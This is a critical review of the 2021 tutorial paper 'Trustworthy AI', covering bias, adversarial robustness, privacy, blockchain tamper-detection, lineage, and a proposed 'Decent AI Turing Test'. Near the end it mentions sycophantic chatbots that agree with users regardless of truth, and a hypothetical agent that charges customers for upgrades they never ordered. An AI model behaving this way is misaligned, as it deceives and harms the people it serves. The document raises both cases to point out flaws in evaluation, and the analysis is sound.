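# "Trustworthy AI" by Richa Singh, Mayank Vatsa and Nalini Ratha (2021)

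## What the paper is and how it divides up trustworthy AI

Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term for artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose fairness, robustness, explainability, privacy, security and origins give people reason to rely on them. Interest in the idea grew as researchers found faults in systems that had scored well in tests. Wing (2020) gave several examples in *Trustworthy AI*, an essay from Columbia University. Graffiti can keep an image classifier from recognising a stop sign, added noise can make another classifier misclassify a benign skin lesion as malignant, and risk assessment tools in US courts have shown bias against Black people.

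In *Trustworthy AI*, a separate paper with the same title, Singh, Vatsa and Ratha (2021) put such faults under one heading and argued that researchers should study them together. The paper describes a conference tutorial, a session in which specialists teach the audience about a field. The conference was CODS-COMAD, an Indian data science meeting held from 2 to 4 January 2021. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 2 November 2020, and it appears on pages 449–453 of the conference proceedings. It reports no experiments and consists mostly of lists, definitions, a one-paragraph literature review, a proposal about decent behaviour in machines and four open questions.

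All three authors work in biometrics, the study of recognising people from their faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits. Richa Singh and Mayank Vatsa are professors at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur. Nalini Ratha is a professor at the University at Buffalo and co-wrote *Guide to Biometrics*. Singh's faculty page lists a spring 2020 course called "Dependable Artificial Intelligence", and "dependable AI" is one of the terms the paper defines.

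The paper has drawn little attention. Crossref, a registry that counts citations between scholarly works, listed 10 citations of it in early 2026, and there is even less published discussion of it. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, included the paper in a review of 254 works and placed it among the surveys of trustworthy AI. They marked only five works, including this one, as fully covering all four of their categories (trustworthiness, ethics, explainability, and privacy with security). But they reported findings from several other surveys and none from this one, which seems reasonable because the paper covers a broad range of topics but presents no results.

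### The components in plain words

Cheng and Varshney (2021) also wanted to connect these topics. In the same month, their *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* criticized existing technical fixes as narrow, aimed mostly at scoring and classification, and too focused on fairness. Singh and colleagues also start with fairness but go well beyond it.

Singh, Vatsa and Ratha mainly use "bias" to mean that a system works less well for some groups of people than for others. They give face recognition and language translation as examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in a much longer survey also titled *Trustworthy AI*, report that dictation software typically recognises men's voices better than women's. Work on bias is divided into estimation, which means measuring the gap between groups, and mitigation, which means shrinking it, for example by changing the training data or the training procedure.

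Adversarial robustness concerns adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a model give a wrong output. For example, changing a few words can get a spam email past a filter. The paper divides this topic into detection, which means noticing that someone has altered the input, and mitigation, which means getting the right answer anyway. Singh and colleagues worry about public opinion as well as safety, because these attacks have left many users thinking that anyone can easily fool an AI system.

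Explainability is a system's ability to give people an understandable account of why it reached a decision. "Trustworthy AI" names medicine and law enforcement as fields where "black box decision making is not acceptable". Göllner and colleagues describe two broad ways to get an explanation. Developers can build a model that people can follow directly, such as a short tree of yes-or-no questions, or they can apply a separate method to a model nobody can follow to estimate what drove its output. "Trustworthy AI" pairs explainability with interpretability and does not distinguish them. Göllner and colleagues found no agreement on the difference in the wider literature, though some researchers reserve "interpretability" for understanding how a whole model works.

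Privacy matters because models often learn from personal data and can leak it. Liu and colleagues give the example of dialogue models that memorise credit card numbers from the conversations used in training, so that a later user can draw them out. A subtler leak is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Several techniques limit the damage:

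- Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation. In the standard definition, take any two datasets that differ in one person's record. The probability of any given result may differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. More noise buys more privacy and costs precision.
- Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on data without reading it. The owner encrypts the data and sends it to a third party. The third party does the calculation on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted result, which only the owner can unlock.
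- Federated learning leaves the data where it is. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends back only the changes to the model, which a central server averages.

Singh and colleagues say that AI systems had "barely benefited" from fully homomorphic encryption by the time they wrote. They also say that AI itself can threaten privacy, because algorithms can use pictures from social media to identify people whose faces are blurred.

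Singh, Vatsa and Ratha hoped that blockchain could help make AI secure. A blockchain is a shared ledger in which each new block of entries contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, its block's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other holders of the ledger can see the tampering. They expected marketplaces for AI to emerge in which buyers, sellers and data owners have no prior reason to trust one another, and they thought a shared ledger could provide that trust. But they wrote that what blockchain could do for AI was "still to be explored".

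Lineage is the record of which data, model designs and tests a system came from. A buyer can use it to see under what conditions the developer measured the advertised accuracy, and the people who supplied the data can get credit. In a product that chains several models together, attribution also means identifying which model produced a given output. Engineers need this to explain errors and to notice when somebody has swapped a component. Singh and colleagues want a common minimum of disclosure for all AI systems but do not say what it should contain.

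The remaining component is decent AI, their term for AI that keeps to the social behaviour expected between people.

### Three versions of the list

The abstract in CODS-COMAD's *Tutorials* (2021), the conference's own announcement of the paper, lists five components of trustworthy AI. The paper's published abstract lists six, and its introduction lists seven.

| Conference page (5) | Paper's abstract (6) | Paper's introduction (7) |
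|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Bias and fairness | Bias and fairness |
| Explainability | Explainability | Explainability and interpretability |
| Mitigation of adversarial attacks | Mitigation of adversarial attacks | Adversarial robustness |
| Privacy and security in model building | Privacy and security in model building | Privacy-preserving AI |
| – | – | Trustworthiness and security via blockchain |
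| Model attribution | Model attribution | Credit, lineage and transparency |
| – | Being decent | Decent AI |

The conference page looks like an earlier draft to which the authors later added decency. The count rises from six to seven because privacy and security become separate entries. Security shares its entry with blockchain, which is odd because blockchain is a particular technology, while the other entries are properties a system might have or lack. The authors had already published on protecting neural networks with blockchain, which probably explains the separate entry.

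A smaller change of wording narrows the subject. The conference page describes brittleness to "minor changes in the input data", which becomes "minor adversarial changes" in the paper. A dirty camera lens or a patient's mistake on a form also changes the input, but neither involves an adversary. The definition of robustness that the authors quote later covers such accidental faults, yet none of the seven topics is about them.

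### What the European requirements include and the tutorial leaves out

Singh and colleagues quote the seven requirements in the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI as an outside standard, and say that researchers have pursued several directions for addressing them. They do not match the requirements to topics one by one, so this report does so below.

| EU requirement | Matching topic in the tutorial |
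|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Adversarial robustness; security via blockchain |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-preserving AI |
| Transparency | Explainability and interpretability; credit, lineage and transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias and fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | None by name; lineage helps in part |

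Some of the matches are partial. The European robustness requirement includes a fallback plan for when a system fails, and the fairness requirement includes accessibility for disabled people and a say for those whom the system affects. None of these is among the tutorial's topics. The tutorial touches on well-being only in a passing reference to a survey of AI for social good, and it does not discuss energy use. The introduction mentions accountability as something that bias puts at risk. A good record of lineage would help an auditor find out what went wrong, but the accountability requirement also covers redress, a way for a harmed person to have the decision put right, which lineage alone does not provide.

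The lack of human oversight is the most serious of these gaps. A lender's model could treat groups equally, resist tampering, explain its refusals, protect its data, be fully documented and always be polite, yet still turn down an applicant by mistake, with no employee authorized to overrule it. The lender would fail the first requirement on the European list despite satisfying every topic in the tutorial.

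In July 2021, Liu and colleagues divided trustworthy AI into six dimensions: safety and robustness, non-discrimination and fairness, explainability, privacy, accountability and auditability, and environmental well-being. The last two fill gaps in the tutorial. Under accountability, they ask that a third party be able to assess a system and that someone bear responsibility when it fails. On the environment, they cite an estimate that training BERT, a language model from 2018, emitted about 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide, comparable to a round-trip flight across America. Their survey has no separate dimension for decency and treats sexist and racist chatbot replies as an example of bias.

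Human oversight is also missing from their six. They call it just as important as the others but leave it for future work because few computational methods for it existed. The same reason may well explain the tutorial's choices, since technical researchers tend to list the properties for which they have techniques.

### Five neighbouring terms

Nowhere do Singh and colleagues define trustworthy AI itself. Instead they compare it with five "similar concepts", each with a short definition:

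- **Robust AI** copes with errors while it is running and with erroneous input.
- **Ethical AI** follows the ethics of artificial intelligence, a field that covers both how people should behave when they design, use and treat intelligent machines and how the machines themselves should behave.
- **Fair AI** gives results that do not depend on sensitive traits such as gender, ethnicity or disability.
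- **Safe AI** supports the effort to deploy AI in ways that do not harm humanity.
- **Dependable AI** is reliable, verifiable, explainable and secure.

The definitions of robust, ethical and fair AI quote Wikipedia articles, and the definition of safe AI quotes a blog post by Faculty, an AI company. Only the definition of dependable AI has no outside source. This is forgivable in a tutorial handout, but it causes problems. The Wikipedia text on ethics describes a branch of study whose subjects include superintelligence. Singh, Vatsa and Ratha then call a system ethical if it follows "this ethics guidelines", although a branch of study is not a set of guidelines and ethicists disagree with one another. The blog post likewise describes an endeavour, and it refers to harm to humanity, which leaves open whether a wrong diagnosis that hurts one patient counts as unsafe. Liu and colleagues are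 stricter and expect that no system will harm anyone under any conditions.

A system can have some of the five properties and lack others, which suggests that they are distinct. A program that approves every loan application is fair under the quoted definition, since no trait of the applicant makes any difference, and robust, since no typing error can change its answer. But it doesn't separate good credit risks from bad ones, so it is not reliable and therefore not dependable. A face-matching system that is reliable, verifiable, explainable and secure is dependable, but if a government uses it to track its critics, it is, on most views, unethical.

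Other pairs are much harder to distinguish. A system that breaks down on faulty input is hardly reliable, so dependable AI seems to include robust AI. Few people would call a system ethical if it were unsafe or discriminated unfairly, so ethical AI plausibly includes both safe and fair AI. The five terms then reduce to two large, overlapping groups, one about whether a system works as promised and the other about whether it treats people as it should. Singh and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that dependable AI connects the other themes.

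"Verifiable" is the most demanding word in the set, and Singh, Vatsa and Ratha don't explain it. Wing shows how much it could involve. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a system M has a property P, written M ⊨ P, for all inputs and not just those somebody tried. A learned model also depends on data, so Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data on which the guarantee is supposed to hold. This includes new data, which is hard to describe correctly. A proof also requires a formal definition of the property, which not every desirable property has. Wing doubts that transparency or ethics will ever get one.

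Loose vocabulary was common in the field. Göllner and colleagues found that European policy documents used shifting terms for the goal of trustworthy AI, mostly without defining them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examined the language of 2.3 million AI-related publications from 2010 to 2021. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, CSET warns that policymakers and researchers may be misunderstanding each other because they use the same key terms to mean different things.

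### Two meanings of fairness

Something similar happens inside the tutorial paper with the word "fair". The introduction describes bias as unequal performance across groups. The quoted definition of fairness is about something else, namely whether results are independent of sensitive traits. For a yes-or-no decision, this second standard can be written as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

where Ŷ = 1 means that the system says yes, and A is the group to which a person belongs. In words, both groups must have the same chance of a yes. Statisticians call this statistical parity.

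Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group a and 30 in group b would repay it. A perfect predictor approves exactly those people. It performs equally well on both groups, with no errors in either, so the introduction gives no reason to call it biased. But it approves 60% of group a and 30% of group b, so it is unfair under the quoted definition.

To satisfy that definition, the lender has to accept some mistakes. If it approves 45 people from each group and chooses them as accurately as possible, it turns away 15 people in group a who would have repaid and lends to 15 people in group b who will not repay. Any other shared approval rate between 30% and 60% also produces at least 30 mistakes among the 200 applicants, and rates outside that range produce more.

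The 45% policy also shows that "performance" is ambiguous. Both groups now have an error rate of 15%, so by that measure the system again performs equally well for both. But it refuses a quarter of the good borrowers in group a and none in group b. Whether performance is equal depends on which errors one counts, and Singh and colleagues do not specify this.

Wing had already pointed out in February 2020 that there are many reasonable notions of fairness, including statistical parity, and that some are incompatible with others. She added that a developer might reasonably give up some accuracy for a fairer model. Which notion is right depends on the case. If group b repays less often because of past discrimination, there is an argument for parity in lending. Parity between men and women would be absurd for a program that guesses people's gender from photographs, because every correct answer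 depends on the trait that parity requires the program to ignore. Such a program should be equally accurate for everyone. Singh, Vatsa and Ratha work on face analysis, and equal accuracy is the sense of fairness that fits most of their examples.

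## The research behind the components

Singh or Vatsa co-wrote 12 of the tutorial paper's 51 references, and Ratha co-wrote eight of those 12. Of the 12, five study adversarial perturbations, two study bias, one studies privacy, and one is a 2020 survey of attacks and bias in face recognition. The tutorial cites the other three for protecting neural networks with cryptography or blockchain, although the title of one, "DNDNet: Reconfiguring CNN for Adversarial Robustness", suggests that it belongs with the work on perturbations. None of the 12 is about explainability, lineage or decency. The tutorial cites only a survey of databases and AI on data lineage.

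The tutorial gives no numbers from this research. The studies it draws on date from 2018 to 2020 and mostly use photographs of faces. They tested networks that are now old, so their percentages describe the field as it was then.

### Distorted faces

A face verification system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) tested four systems that use deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations, and a commercial matcher that did not use deep learning. The photographs came from two public databases, MEDS (858 images of 518 people) and PaSC (4,688 images of 293 people). The researchers distorted half the images in each database with black grid lines, noisy pixels, or masks over the eyes, forehead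 or beard area.

They set each system to accept 1% of the pairs that show different people. For three of the systems, the table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that each then accepted.

| System | MEDS, original | MEDS, grid lines | MEDS, eyes covered | PaSC, original | PaSC, grid lines | PaSC, eyes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 66.7 | 49.5 | 16.4 | 39.4 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
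| VGG-Face | 78.4 | 50.3 | 10.9 | 54.3 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Commercial matcher | 24.1 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 40.3 | 24.3 | 0.0 |

On PaSC, the grid lines lowered VGG-Face's score by 51 percentage points and the commercial matcher's by 16. (The text of the study gives 28 points for VGG-Face, but that is its drop on MEDS.) Lines and noise generally hurt the deep networks more than the commercial matcher. This did not hold for masks, since the commercial matcher accepted no genuine pairs once the eyes were covered.

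On VGG-Face, these simple distortions did about as much damage as two published attacks that calculate a perturbation from the network. Sunglasses might have similar effects by accident, so the authors had already studied something close to accidental faults, which the tutorial's topics leave out.

To detect distorted images, Goswami and colleagues compared what happens inside the network with what is normal. They ran 40,000 clean photographs from a third database through it and averaged the output of each layer i, which gave μ_i. For a new image I, whose output at layer i is φ_i(I), they calculated

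Ψ_i = Σ_z |φ_i(I)_z − μ_iz| / (|φ_i(I)_z| + |μ_iz|)

where z runs over the numbers in that layer's output. A large Ψ_i means that the layer's response is unusual. VGG-Face has 20 such layers, so each image yields 20 distances. A standard classifier, trained on 10,000 clean and 10,000 distorted photographs, then sorts images into clean and distorted on the basis of these distances. Guessing would be right half the time. With VGG-Face, the detector was right for more than 99% of PaSC images and for 84–87% of MEDS images. It raised false alarms on very bright or dark photographs, and MEDS has more of those.

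When the detector flags an image, a repair step switches off some filters by setting them to zero, and smooths the image. A filter is a part of a layer that responds to one kind of visual pattern. The researchers chose the filters that distortion affected most, in the layers it affected most, by comparing each filter's response to clean and distorted versions of the same photographs.

The repair step recovered only part of the loss. On PaSC, distortion lowered VGG-Face from 54.3% to 14.6%, and the repair raised it to 24.8%. On MEDS, it fell from 78.4% to 30.5% and rose to 40.6% after repair. The best result, for the LightCNN network on MEDS, recovered about two fifths of the loss. The test was also fairly easy, because the detector and the repair step were both trained on the same five kinds of distortion used in the test.

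### A defence with a proof

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks had defeated most defences tested only against known attacks. The tutorial cites their alternative, randomized smoothing, as a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the output.

The method works with any image classifier f. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. No perturbation smaller than

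R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. If f gave the leading answer on 99% of the noisy copies and the runner-up on 1%, R would rise to about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst case. A perturbation of size d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all classifiers that answer A on a share p_A of the original cloud, the one whose share of A falls most has a straight boundary perpendicular to the shift. With only two possible answers, its share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). That stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. Since f might be this classifier, nobody can prove a larger R from the two probabilities alone.

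Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change each of 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the range. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Size of perturbation | Correct answer with a certificate | Correct answer with no attack |
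|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to classify. Certifying one image took 110 seconds because the method needed about 100,000 noisy copies, while an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. Each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Singh and colleagues call this "slight robustness", which seems fair. Even a single black line, one pixel wide, drawn across a mid-grey image 224 pixels wide is a change of size √224 × 0.5, or about 7.5. The certificates in the table therefore do not cover the grid lines that badly degraded VGG-Face's performance.

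### Tampering with the network itself

An attacker who can reach the computer that runs a model does not need to touch the input. Changing the model's parameters, the numbers that it learned in training, can also ruin its answers. Goel, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *DeepRing*, presented an attack of this kind and a defence that organises the network as a blockchain. The same researchers set out the mechanism in a follow-up, *Securing CNN Model and Biometric Template using Blockchain* (2020). Each layer becomes a block with its own hash, or cryptographic fingerprint:

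HASH_i = H(HASH_{i−1}, params_i)

H is the hash function, and params_i are the parameters of layer i. Changing a parameter therefore alters the hashes of its own layer and all later ones. The hash of a "notary" block at the end depends on the whole chain, so comparing it with its earlier value reveals tampering anywhere in the network. The first hash that no longer matches shows which layer was changed.

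The survey *Security and Privacy in IoT Using Machine Learning and Blockchain* (Nazar and colleagues, 2020) gives the results for DeepRing. The attack lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by about 21% on CIFAR-10, 47% on MNIST and 34% on Tiny ImageNet, three standard image collections, but did not lower the accuracy of the DeepRing versions. In the follow-up, the researchers tampered with the stored face records that the system compares with new photographs. Accuracy on one database fell from 90.79% to 3.44% in an ordinary system and stayed at 90.79% in theirs.

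A hash can reveal a change but cannot undo it, so the follow-up system restores the correct record from its last stable state. The perfect score is not very impressive because this method requires an intact copy, which makes full recovery unsurprising.

This design does not stop a perturbed input, because the hashes depend on the parameters, not the image. If someone submits a face with grid lines across it, every hash still matches and the intact network gives a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues also encrypt the data passed between layers, which makes it harder to work out an attack by watching the network's calculations, but someone can draw grid lines without knowing those calculations. The design also does not guard against bad training data, since the hashes would then protect bad parameters. Nazar and colleagues raise the same problem for blockchains in general, which cannot repair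 data that was already corrupt when it was added.

It is also unclear how much the blockchain adds. A company that runs its own model could keep a signed hash of the parameters on a separate machine and regularly check the model against it. A shared ledger makes more sense for the AI marketplaces that the tutorial predicts.

Research on the problem has continued. Pereira, Paulin and Hennebert, in *Beyond Histotrust*, propose a blockchain-based alert and compare how long it takes to spread with how long tampering takes to affect a network's decisions. In June 2026, *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* introduced PARDEF, a defence against several kinds of tampering with stored parameters.

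### Unequal accuracy by race and age

A network can also fail when nobody has tampered with anything. In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019) ran 36 experiments on four networks to see how face verification varies with race and age. Psychologists have long known that people recognise faces of their own race more easily, and the researchers wanted to know whether networks behave similarly.

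They trained one network design from scratch, once on white faces only and once on Black faces only, and again counted the same-person pairs each version accepted. The version trained on white faces accepted 79.2% of the pairs of white faces and 34.3% of the pairs of Black faces. The version trained on Black faces accepted 84.3% of the pairs of Black faces and 28.9% of the pairs of white faces.

The white faces came from one database and the Black faces from another, so an unfamiliar style of photograph may have caused some of the drop in performance. Nagpal and colleagues checked this on a third database, Racial Faces in the Wild, which contains ordinary pictures from the internet. On its white faces, the version trained on Black faces did about 22% worse than the version trained on white faces. The corresponding drop in the main experiment was more than 60%, so the difference between databases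 probably explains part of that drop but not all of it.

Few developers would train a face recognition system on one race only. The more practical experiments used three networks that had already learned from millions of photographs. On Racial Faces in the Wild, they accepted these percentages of same-person pairs:

| Network | White faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 90.6 | 77.3 |
| SENet50 | 90.4 | 76.4 |
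| LightCNN-29 | 82.1 | 58.2 |

ResNet50 wrongly rejected 9.4% of pairs of white faces and 22.7% of pairs of Black faces. On the other two databases, where the photographs were more uniform, its gap was only 2.4 percentage points, so easy test images can hide most of the problem. The gap for children was larger. ResNet50 and SENet50 accepted fewer than 45% of same-person pairs for children under 15, against 81–83% for people aged 15 to 32.

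Heat maps suggested that the version trained on white faces relied mainly on the eyes, and the version trained on Black faces on the nose and chin. Nagpal and colleagues point to similar differences in how people describe faces and conclude that networks mimic human bias. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because models generally do worse on material unlike their training data, and a resemblance between heat maps and human descriptions does not establish a shared cause. Their finding that large training sets reduce the gap without closing it is better supported.

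The study reports genuine pairs that a system missed. It does not compare false matches between groups, even though its opening example is of false matches, made when Amazon's Rekognition wrongly identified 28 members of the US Congress as criminals in 2018. A missed match is a nuisance for someone unlocking a phone, but a false match in a police search can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, so a fair test would have to report both kinds of error.

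### Privacy and its conflict with robustness

Perturbations can also serve the person in the photograph. Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, used them to hide chosen attributes, such as gender, while keeping the face recognisable. One of their examples is a driving licence photograph, which should confirm a person's identity and reveal nothing else to automated analysis. Their algorithm starts from an image I and looks for an altered image T that minimises

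f(T) + ‖I − T‖² + D(Id_I, Id_T)

The term f(T) is positive until an attribute classifier outputs the desired label, for example "female" for a man. The user can also choose some attributes to keep unchanged. The second term keeps the two images looking alike, and the third keeps them close in the features that a face recognition system uses to tell people apart.

The classifier identified gender correctly in 91% of 3,706 photographs from the MUCT database before the change and in none afterwards. An earlier method left about 23% of its test images correctly classified. Face recognition curves changed little. In the CelebA database, the algorithm hid gender, smiling and attractiveness together in over 96% of images.

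However, anyone who knew that a photograph had gone through the algorithm could still work out the person's gender. The experiment used only two values for gender and the classifier was wrong every time, so reversing its answer would always give the correct one. An accuracy of 50% would have given better privacy than 0%. Chhabra and colleagues also tested the perturbations on the same classifier they had used to build them, so it is unclear whether a different classifier would make the same mistakes. And because the pictures look the same as before, the method offers no protection from human viewers.

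This form of privacy depends on attribute classifiers being easy to fool. Training a classifier to withstand small perturbations would make it more robust, but the disguise would stop working and the person photographed would have less privacy. The tutorial says researchers should understand the "interlinkages" between its components but does not discuss this one.

The best evidence in "Trustworthy AI" that the components interact comes from *Robust or Private?* by Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019). They studied adversarial training, in which developers generate perturbed images during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. They compared one network trained this way with two ordinary networks, all on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Then they tried model inversion, an attack that attempts to reconstruct training images from a model. In its basic form, the attack starts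 with a plain grey image and adjusts it to make the model increasingly confident that it shows, say, a bird.

An ordinary network classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, but the image had little recognisable content. The robust network took 1,136 steps, and the result was much clearer. Mejia and colleagues explain that almost any starting point is close to meaningless patterns that an ordinary network classifies with high confidence, so the search ends at one of these before it reaches a realistic image. Adversarial training removes many of these patterns, and with them the accidental protection they gave the training data. The average distance from a reconstruction to the most similar training image was 82.4 for the robust network, against 97.1 and 132.5 for the ordinary ones.

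The study was small, with one fully trained robust network and one dataset. The robust network trained for twice as long as the ordinary network of the same design and had a wider gap between its accuracy on training images and on new ones (99.7% and 78.5%, against 95.7% and 84.9%). Some of the leak may come from this overfitting. Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish recovering a particular training image from producing a picture of what birds in the dataset generally look like. Singh, Vatsa and Ratha also cite the study in a sentence about "black-box attacks", in which an attacker sees only a model's outputs, but the study's attacks used the network's internal gradients.

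Later research found that the conflict exists but depends on the circumstances. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, found that all six robust training methods they tested made membership inference easier. But Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved for a simple kind of data that adversarial training can raise or lower this risk, depending on the size of the perturbations and of the training set. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared several training methods on three datasets and likewise found that a more robust model does not necessarily leak more. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) attributed the privacy of training data to features that are not adversarially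 robust, which fits the explanation Mejia and colleagues gave seven years earlier.

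## Decent AI and the Decent AI Turing Test

Decency is the component that Singh and colleagues added themselves. They say that earlier work had not discussed it directly, and they argue for it in four steps:

1. People expect an AI system that interacts with them to follow the social habits that people follow with one another.
2. Developers generally train such systems on "noisy" text and do not train them to be decent.
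3. Several systems have behaved indecently, and many of these are no longer in service as a result.
4. A trustworthy system must therefore also be decent.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

The first step has the best support. Its wording closely follows *How should my chatbot interact?* (Chaves and Gerosa, 2019), a survey of 56 studies of text chatbots, which found that people become frustrated with chatbots that lack social skills. In one of the studies, 93% of participants said "please", "thanks" or something similar at least once to a task-management chatbot, although it could not handle such remarks. The survey has separate sections on manners and on "moral agency", which means acting on social notions of right and wrong, so the topic was less new than the tutorial suggests.

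But social habits are not always decent. Chaves and Gerosa also cite evidence that people prefer a chatbot that fits gender stereotypes about its job. A developer who catered to this preference would reinforce a prejudice by following a common habit. The first step therefore needs to refer to the norms people ought to follow, which Singh and colleagues do not specify.

"Trustworthy AI" cites three sources for the third step. One of them, the survey, describes two clear cases of indecent behaviour. The first is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that became racist, sexist and harassing within hours. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day, though the survey's discussion of the case does not mention this. The second is Zo, a chatbot that made discriminatory remarks even though its vocabulary lacked specific racist words.

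The second source hardly fits the claim. Lasek and Jessa (2013), in *Chatbots for Customer Service on Hotels' Websites*, analysed 17,413 user messages from 4,165 conversations with a hotel chatbot. The indecency they measured came from the users, with 2.3% of their messages vulgar and 1.8% sexual. The chatbot had a limited stock of replies and politely steered people back to the hotel's services. Lasek and Jessa do not report that any hotel withdrew it.

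The third source is more relevant. In *#MeToo* (2018), Cercas Curry and Rieser studied how conversational systems respond to sexual harassment. They wrote 35 prompts based on real users' messages and sent them to four commercial assistants, four chatbots that follow hand-written rules, three chatbots trained on data and one they trained themselves. For comparison, they also tested six adult-only chatbots, which are designed to flirt.

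Of the 689 responses, 40.5% were classed as nonsensical, a category that included silence, search results and "I don't know". Another 26.1% were negative, which covered polite refusals, changes of subject and insults. About 22% were flirtatious, mostly from the adult chatbots. The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. The chatbots trained on data were often incoherent, sometimes seemed to flirt and sometimes swore back.

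This supports the claim that some systems responded indecently, but Cercas Curry and Rieser do not report any withdrawals either. Tay is one system that its owner shut down for indecency, but the tutorial's sources do not establish that there were "many".

### Clean data and training for conduct

The same experiment complicates the second step. Cercas Curry and Rieser trained their own chatbot on 20,000 pairs of messages from Reddit, a discussion site, after filtering out profanity. Some of its answers still seemed flirtatious. When asked about the size of its breasts, it replied, "How about you ask me?" No word in that reply is indecent, and a reader finds it flirtatious only because of the question. Cercas Curry and Rieser concluded that biased data does not cause the problem.

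That conclusion is too strong. Their filter targeted swear words and related queries, so flirtatious exchanges in clean language could have remained in the data. The result does show that removing bad words is not enough. Chaves and Gerosa add that a chatbot trained only on clean text may not recognise abuse, and so cannot respond to it sensibly. Both points support the other half of the second step, that developers need to train for decency as well as clean the data.

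Developers now do this routinely, so the second step is out of date. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of a model's answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model that scores answers, then trains the first model to give answers that score highly. Because people see the message as well as the answer, they can reject a flirtatious reply that a filter for bad words would let through.

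Training for conduct can also make a test of decency less informative, because a model trained on the test's questions may score higher without behaving better elsewhere.

The fourth step makes sense only for systems that deal with people socially. A model that marks tumours on scans cannot be polite or rude, but doctors can still have good reason to rely on it. The step is more plausible for chatbots. Cercas Curry and Rieser mention reports of children learning poor manners from voice assistants. They also warn that developers who judge a system by customer satisfaction may end up with one that agrees with users "regardless of what is factually or morally right". Few people would call a person who behaved that way decent, however pleasant they were to talk to.

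### How the test works

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes for intelligent if a judge who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Singh and colleagues adapt this into the Decent AI Turing Test, which they define as a way to determine whether a computer is capable of "thinking and behaving like a decent human being". A human evaluator asks a question and receives an answer without knowing whether it came from an AI or a decent person, then judges whether the answer is correct and decent. The AI passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell its responses from the person's.

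The tutorial does not say whether the evaluator's judgements of correctness and decency affect the result. On a literal reading, which the wording favours, only the evaluator's ability to identify the source matters. An AI that answers correctly and decently but always writes in numbered lists would fail, because the lists would identify it. On a looser reading, the AI passes if evaluators judge its answers correct and decent as often as they do the person's, so the lists would not matter.

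Singh and colleagues also do not say how many questions the evaluator asks or what counts as "reliably", and either can decide whether an AI passes. Suppose the AI fails only if the evaluator gets a score that a guesser would reach in at most 5% of tests. With ten answers, the evaluator must identify nine sources correctly, since a guesser gets eight or more about 5.5% of the time. An evaluator who is right 70% of the time will reach nine in only about 15% of tests, so the AI usually passes. With 100 answers, the threshold is 59, and the same evaluator reaches it more than 99% of the time, so the same AI almost always fails.

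### Where the test gives the wrong answer

An assistant that stays patient when asked the same question for the fortieth time and knows the answer to nearly everything would fail the test. Few decent people are that courteous and well informed, so an evaluator would soon recognise it as an AI. Its developer could get it to pass by making it more ignorant and irritable.

The opposite error, passing a program that behaves badly, is more dangerous. A travel agent program could answer every question kindly and accurately, then charge customers for upgrades they did not order. It would still pass, because the evaluator sees only the answers. The formal definition includes "behaving", but the procedure examines only how the program answers questions. This omission has become more important as companies use AI to carry out tasks as well as to talk.

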